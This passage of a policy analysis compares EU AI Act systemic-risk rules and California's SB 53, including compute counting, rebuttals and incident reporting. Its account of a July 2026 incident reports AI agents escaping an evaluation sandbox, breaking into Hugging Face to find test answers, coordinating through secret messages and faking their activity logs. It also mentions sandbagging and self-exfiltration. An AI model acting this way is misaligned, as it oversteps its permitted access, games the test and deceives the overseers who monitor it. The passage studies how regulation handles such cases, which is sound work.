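To designate a model, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces. Three measure the model's scale by its number of parameters, training data and training compute. Two count its registered business users and registered end-users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 business users in the EU. The other two concern the kinds of input and output a model handles and its performance in evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can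 use. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This matters for AI agents because better tools can make them more capable without more training.

Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. A specialised biological model that can do little else therefore falls outside the EU class, however dangerous it is, whereas the US order set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

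### What counts towards 10^25

The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under their general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, including those that use faster, less precise arithmetic.

| Use of compute | Counted? |
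|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
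| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff how to train better | No |

It makes sense to leave out evaluations, since counting them would penalise developers for testing. Some of the other exclusions are harder to defend.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them synthetic. To get the synthetic tokens, it generates 10 trillion with an existing model of the same size and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes only 2 operations per parameter, because there is no backward step.

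| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Assumed | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The main run alone is below the threshold, but generating the synthetic data takes the model over it. If the developer counted only the samples it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24. If it made the synthetic data public, the total would be 9.0 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, but the exclusion also lets a developer near the threshold stay under it by publishing its synthetic data, which competitors could then use.

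Whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro crosses the threshold could depend on the same rules. Its main run used about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 6 × 10^23, or 6% of the main run, would take it over. Reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data both count, and together they could plausibly use that much.

The distillation rule leaves out much more compute. Say a teacher model has 1 trillion active parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. If it privately generates 500 billion tokens for training a smaller model, the smaller model's developer must count the 10^24 FLOP spent generating them, but not the 10^26 FLOP spent training the teacher.

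### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission.

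If training the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could use up to 2 × 10^25 to modify it without passing the one-third mark. That is twice the amount that would put a model trained from scratch in the class. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute must instead compare its modification with a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. This test is stricter for very large models, so a company has a reason to estimate the original compute if it can.

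The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at about 1% of the compute used in the main training run. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, which changes its risk far more than its compute. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that removes safeguards this way as a provider, but it would have to learn of the case by some means other than the compute test.

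### From notification to decision

Developers reserve chips long before training begins, so they can know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*. If the developer of the invented model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP completes its estimate on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, two weeks later, even though training has not started. It gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how it calculated it.

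A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute. The Commission treats a model and everything its developer later builds from the same main training run as one model, so training after release can also bring it above the threshold.

With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must show that the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the developer can support with benchmark results or, before training is complete, with forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, data and training methods.

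The arguments must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The European Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the invented model, at 10% over, has a better chance than one at ten times the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. In its view, the risks remain and the developer must keep managing them, although the safeguards can count towards that duty.

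If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it sends a draft decision and lets the developer see the file and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the developer has to comply with the systemic-risk duties in the meantime, so submitting a weak case does not delay them.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because more training has made the model much better, or if the original evidence turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

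| How the model enters the class | When the duties begin | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, with notification | When the model meets the condition | The Commission accepts the developer's arguments |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the developer | Reassessment, at the earliest after six months |
| Designation after the developer failed to notify | Backdated to when the model met the condition | No specific procedure |

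A request for reassessment must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months to ask again. Article 52 provides no similar reassessment for a developer whose original counter-arguments failed, even if the most advanced models later become far more capable than its own.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

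A model in the class is subject to four duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

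This goes well beyond the US order's reporting duties, because the developer must run the tests and act on the results. The developer must also keep doing so for as long as the model is in use, with more thorough assessments before important decisions. According to the European Commission, serious incidents include theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its parameters out of the developer's control.

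Crossing the threshold matters especially for developers of open-source models, who lose the Act's exemption from several documentation duties. Recital 112 adds that early notification is particularly valuable for these models, because a developer may find it harder to comply once anyone can download the model.

Article 55 gives little detail on how to evaluate a model. More is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it the tools users are likely to give it, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately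 underperforms on tests. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They then send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

The Code also requires each signatory to assign four roles within the company, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Banks divide responsibility for risk in much the same way, so that the people who profit from a loan are not the only ones who judge it.

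The Code is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the Act by other means. The European Commission then expects the developer to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Following the Code can also reduce a fine.

### How rebuttal differs from a floor

The EU class combines two of the forms described earlier, the rebuttable presumption and the alternative triggers:

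in the class = (compute > 10^25 and no accepted rebuttal) or high-impact capabilities or designation

The rebuttal lets a detailed assessment overrule the crude measure, which a bank's risk models cannot do to its leverage ratio.

The Commission has narrowed the difference by limiting what a developer can argue. It refuses to consider safeguards, much as Basel does not let banks subtract collateral from their exposure. In both cases the company may have reduced the risk, but the regulator does not want the crude measure to depend on the company's claim that it has.

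The limits also change the outcome for Model A, the large model from the first section whose evaluators missed a dangerous capability. Under a simple presumption, that mistake released its developer from all duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would have to show that Model A is less capable than the most advanced models, despite having used five times the threshold. Failing to find a particular danger would not be enough, and the argument fails if Model A does well on general benchmarks. Leading developers would also find this argument awkward to make, because they advertise the capabilities they would have to deny.

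Model A therefore probably stays in the class. Missing the capability still does harm, because the developer chooses its mitigations according to the risk it has found. Only the duties to run evaluations, secure the model and report incidents apply regardless of the assessment's result. These duties are the closest thing in the Act to a floor, but a weaker one than the leverage ratio, because "adequate" security leaves room for judgement and an accepted rebuttal removes all three duties.

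High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, which creates another gap. The European Commission expects the bar to rise as those models improve. On a hypothetical scale of skill at designing dangerous pathogens, a model that scores 60 can help an amateur cause mass casualties. This year the best models score 60, and all of them are in the systemic-risk class. Two years later the best score 90, and a small company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that scores 60. That model is as dangerous as this year's best, but the company can truthfully say that the model is far from the frontier.

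The relative definition has some merit. By then, better models may have helped governments and companies strengthen their defences, and the small company's model adds little danger if others like it are already widespread. The definition also spares developers of ordinary models a burden that would otherwise fall on more of them each year. But a model can fall outside the definition because other models have advanced, whereas a bank's risk weights do not fall because other banks have taken on riskier loans. The Act does not require anyone to check that the older capability has become less dangerous.

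### Models below the threshold

The other routes into the class allow a detailed measure to be used to identify models that the compute threshold misses. Model B is the obvious example, since it was distilled from a larger model and recorded at only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An older European Commission explainer says that the power to designate is meant to capture models with an impact equivalent to the most advanced ones.

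The law may already cover Model B without a designation. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the class, whatever its compute, and the European Commission says the duties begin as soon as a model has those capabilities. But it also says that, until it adopts further benchmarks, developers must notify it only if their model crosses the compute threshold or if they modify a model already in the class. Model B's developer could therefore have all the duties in Article 55 without having to notify the Commission.

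In practice, someone has to notice the model. The scientific panel can raise an alert, and the AI Office can ask developers for information, but these channels work best for models that are already on the market and attracting attention. A compute notification can reach the Commission earlier, before training begins.

The Commission has been slow to develop the detailed route. In October 2025 its research centre published six studies on subjects including the compute threshold, safety benchmarks and the use of reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) describes an internal document that gave low priority that year to setting criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model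 under the criteria already in Annex XIII, but without agreed tests it would have to justify each decision from scratch, as US regulators had to do with MetLife.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

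Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers with models in the systemic-risk class. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly ones that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. Giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine.

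The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help it find models below the threshold, since a developer's staff are likely to know about a dangerous capability before anyone else.

Incident reporting had an early test in September, when OpenAI confirmed publicly that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but would not say when. The timing matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had already complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

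On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Before ordering this, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The Commission has limited ability to check developers' evaluations. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can bring in help, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the Commission will still depend heavily on evidence from the companies it regulates.

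It is hard to tell how the presumption is working. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or disclosed how many developers have notified it, whether any have tried to rebut the presumption, or whether any have succeeded. Large banks, by contrast, must publish their leverage ratios, so outsiders can see how close each one is to the minimum.

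The 10^25 threshold has not changed either, even in the amendments that took effect in summer 2026, which delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Raising it over time would fit the relative definition of high-impact capabilities, since the most advanced models tend to use more compute, but concern about dangerous capabilities in absolute terms is a reason to lower it as training methods improve. The Commission will have to choose between these aims if it ever adjusts the figure, and the only guidance in Article 51 is to "reflect the state of the art".

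## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It revived the 10^26 compute threshold eight months after President Trump revoked the federal order that introduced it, and added a second threshold based on the developer's revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, and a state official said that the event did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The likely reason is the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which would probably have excluded the event whatever the compute threshold.

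### Two lines and the duties behind them

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is built from broad data for many different tasks, so a narrow biological tool falls outside the law, as it does in the EU. The operation count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes after the main training run.

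A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
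| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Leave whistleblowers free to speak | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The revenue threshold has no effect on its own. A company with $5 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the basic duties, but the state cannot seek the law's civil penalty if the start-up ignores them.

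The most demanding duty is the safety framework, in which a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it will then apply, and how it uses outside evaluators. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

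SB 53 lets each company it covers decide which tests to run and which results are too dangerous, then requires the company to follow the rules it has written. A bank that uses its own risk model has less freedom, because regulators write the formula and set the minimum ratio. If an AI company's rules are weak, its remaining duties under SB 53 are mostly about disclosure.

Lawmakers had narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they responded to opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition by regulation. Only the legislature can now change either threshold, whereas the US order let the Commerce Department change its threshold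 and the EU Act lets the Commission do so.

SB 53 also counts only compute that the company itself has used or plans to use, so a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning does not seem to become a frontier developer. The EU rules have a similar weakness, but the Commission can still treat such a company as the provider of a new model.

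New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the Californian approach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so all three have the same gap. They describe the reporting duties in existing state laws as light. They also criticise some of these laws for stopping officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, which could keep important findings inside an Illinois state agency. California lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 has no similar provision for the summaries of internal-use risks.

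### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents involved were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. As far as is known, nobody had told them to.

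One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and the other was unreleased. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion after several days.

In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it found that agents had left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

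Kyla Guru of Anthropic told a state hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after the OpenAI incident. It found three cases in which its models had also entered real organisations' systems, after someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake.

### Which condition failed

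At the same hearing, on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A developer has to report an event only if it involves a frontier model, which depends on compute, and is a "critical safety incident", which depends on what happened. Snow's statement could mean that the incident did not meet the first condition or that it did not meet the second.

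SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights | Death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Resulting harm | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

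The first three require actual harm on a scale the breach did not cause. Arnold and Llerena split the fourth into three tests and find some doubt about each.

The first test is whether the models deceived OpenAI. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The faked logs make deception much easier to argue, but the investigators reported them only after Snow had spoken.

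The second test excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would rule out the breach. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena know of nothing to suggest OpenAI designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

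The last test is the hardest to meet. The deception must show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and this breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. However, models that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the law lists both the loss of control and this kind of attack as routes to catastrophe. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as material. If the breach showed that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 2% rather than 1%, officials could disagree about whether the difference was material, because it is both a doubling and a single percentage point.

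Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or points to greater danger, but the developer has to report only if both are already established.

The official statements also point to the definition of a reportable incident rather than the compute threshold. The Assembly's background paper describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits the fourth kind. The Office of Emergency Services also referred to the type of event when it told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

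The compute threshold may also have failed. OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of either model, and Snow's remark does not settle the matter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, added to the confusion when she said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the threat level that triggers an incident report, but she could at least as plausibly have meant the compute threshold.

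If the definition excluded the breach, amending the law to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would not have made the breach reportable.

### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI did disclose the breach to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

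| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Systemic-risk class, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Disputed |
| Property damage needed | More than $1 billion | "Serious harm" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

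The EU definition of a serious incident is much wider. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it includes serious harm to property, with no minimum amount, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The EU rules are weak in how they treat models still being tested. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, identifies a possible gap here, since the evaluation was internal and the affected model unreleased. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the reporting duty begins once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI held the unreleased model mainly responsible.

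The exemption may not cover this incident, for two reasons. First, it does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, though MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Second, GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so at least one of the models was beyond the testing stage. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the case for a mandatory report would have been weaker, and developers will often test their most capable models before release.

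It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki that its agents had used as a message board, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems. The Commission knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases.

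California's law thus covers unreleased models but hardly any incident short of a disaster. The EU's law covers many more kinds of harm, but perhaps only from models that are already for sale. A law that covered the same models as California's and the same harms as the EU's would fairly clearly have included the Hugging Face breach.

### Calls for a stronger law

Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company changed its position in August 2026 and said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards".

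OpenAI has some interest in a stricter law. Arnold and Llerena observe that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI had just published an embarrassing account of its own failure, and a stricter law would require its competitors to do the same.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which he told Mission Local would have covered the Hugging Face breach. SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to pay for yearly outside audits, and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after critics, including eight members of Congress, called the dangers hypothetical.

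That is plausible but hard to test. Auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's sandbox was weak, or they might have checked the paperwork and missed a flaw nobody knew about. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, argues more modestly that the bill would have let the state start building an audit system earlier. Wiener was running for Congress on the issue at the time. Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law was designed to be updated. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

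Attorney General Rob Bonta could act without an incident report. He opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 itself allows the attorney general to sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, even if the incident that exposed the failure was not reportable. The penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

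### The state's review

Two days after the lawsuit, California released a review of its AI safety laws by the Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.
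- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these headline recommendations changes the 10^26 threshold, but the first could make it less important. The governor's office describes the baseline standards as applying to "all AI developers". Taken literally, that would give every developer basic safety duties, regardless of compute. The rules would then cover a small model distilled from a dangerous large one, but also many harmless models, which lawmakers had deliberately excluded when they narrowed SB 53 the year before.

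State standards would also be closer to a floor than the present law is, because a company can now reduce its obligations by writing a less demanding framework but could not rewrite a state standard. Independent testing would protect the public only as well as the tests work. Officials could use the emergency shutdown power regardless of earlier test results, but they would have to know that there was an emergency. In July the breach had ended before either company announced it, so the wider reporting duty may matter more than the shutdown power.

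The recommendations need new legislation or regulations to take effect, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

### What the public can see

Banks publish their balance sheets, so anyone could see in 2022 that Silicon Valley Bank was below the $250 billion threshold. Under SB 53, a developer releasing a frontier AI model must publish the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the comparable figure, its training compute. The law does not require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold, and it creates no public list of covered models.

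Outsiders also cannot tell whether the law covers a model from its system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model. A developer can comply by including the required facts in a system card, but companies also publish system cards for models that the law may not cover.

As a result, accounts of whom the law covers are vague. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it applies to developers of "the largest foundation models". Bauer-Kahan, a legislator with direct responsibility for the subject, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices facing California in November. If compute figures were public, as bank assets are, anyone could count the models above the threshold.

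Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, but leading developers often keep both secret. Outsiders also need to know how much compute went into reinforcement learning, since SB 53 counts it. If an outside estimate is 8 × 10^25 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure is between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below the 10^26 threshold. The public knows only from Anthropic that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold.

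If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, caused someone's death, SB 53 would encourage its developer to report the incident but would not require it. The whistleblower rules can apply to models below the threshold. They protect certain safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any foundation model, but only if their employer is a frontier developer because of another model.

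SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions behind both thresholds. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two considerations favour compute over capability tests. The third favours compute only if someone other than the developer can see the records. California could allow this without exposing trade secrets by requiring developers to file their compute estimates confidentially with the state, much as EU developers above 10^25 must with the Commission.

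## Frontier Claude models trained below 10^26 and the proposals to lower the line

California must reconsider its 10^26 threshold by 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold therefore misses some of the highly capable models it was meant to identify. In June, Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. By autumn, people who feared for start-ups and people who wanted stricter rules had both objected to a draft federal bill based on that proposal.

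### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure is a small part of *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about pretraining loss, a different way to measure models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

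*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. SB 53 counts that compute too, so a figure without it would have been of little use for applying the law.

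Anthropic did not name the models or give a training compute total for any of them. Its strongest models may well be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations.

Anthropic also did not specify whether it counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data are private, or to train a larger model from which it distilled a smaller one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute could be below 10^26 while the total including Mythos 5's training was well above it.

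Nesov's revised estimate illustrates how little outsiders can tell. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure Nesov guessed 450 billion and 60:

Before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Both guesses were plausible, and they put the same models on opposite sides of the line.

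If Anthropic counts training compute the same way SB 53 does, the Claude models below 10^26 are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic then doesn't have to publish the facts the law requires for frontier models, or report a critical safety incident that involves only these models. It publishes system cards and risk reports anyway, but a competitor could release an equally capable model trained below 10^26 and publish nothing. The EU's presumption still covers any of these models above 10^25.

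backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. Nesov is less sure, because it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the training methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, another developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Frontier models below the line are a serious problem for the law only if those models are dangerous.

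### How fast a fixed line drifts

If better training methods raise efficiency by a factor of g each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates g at about 6. It combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

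Other estimates of g are lower. Pistillo and colleagues cited research in which efficiency doubles every nine months, which gives a g of about 2.5. Nesov's threefold gain gives a g of 3 if it represents a year's progress.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time for a requirement of 10^26 to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed in December 2026 for what needed 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30 months | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
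| 3 | 25 months | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | 15 months | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

At all three rates, training a model as capable as those President Biden's order was written to cover would now take less compute than even the EU's threshold. The order's figure was a guess about where danger might begin, so this doesn't prove that such models are dangerous.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the starting point. Suppose the first model to reach some capability took 10^26 FLOP, although a well-run project could have done it with 3 × 10^25. A year later, another developer needs only 5 × 10^24. Efficiency has grown sixfold relative to the best methods of the year before and twentyfold relative to the actual first model. The sixfold figure is a better guide to technical progress, but if lawmakers set a legal threshold by looking at existing models, the twentyfold figure better describes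 how quickly it goes out of date.

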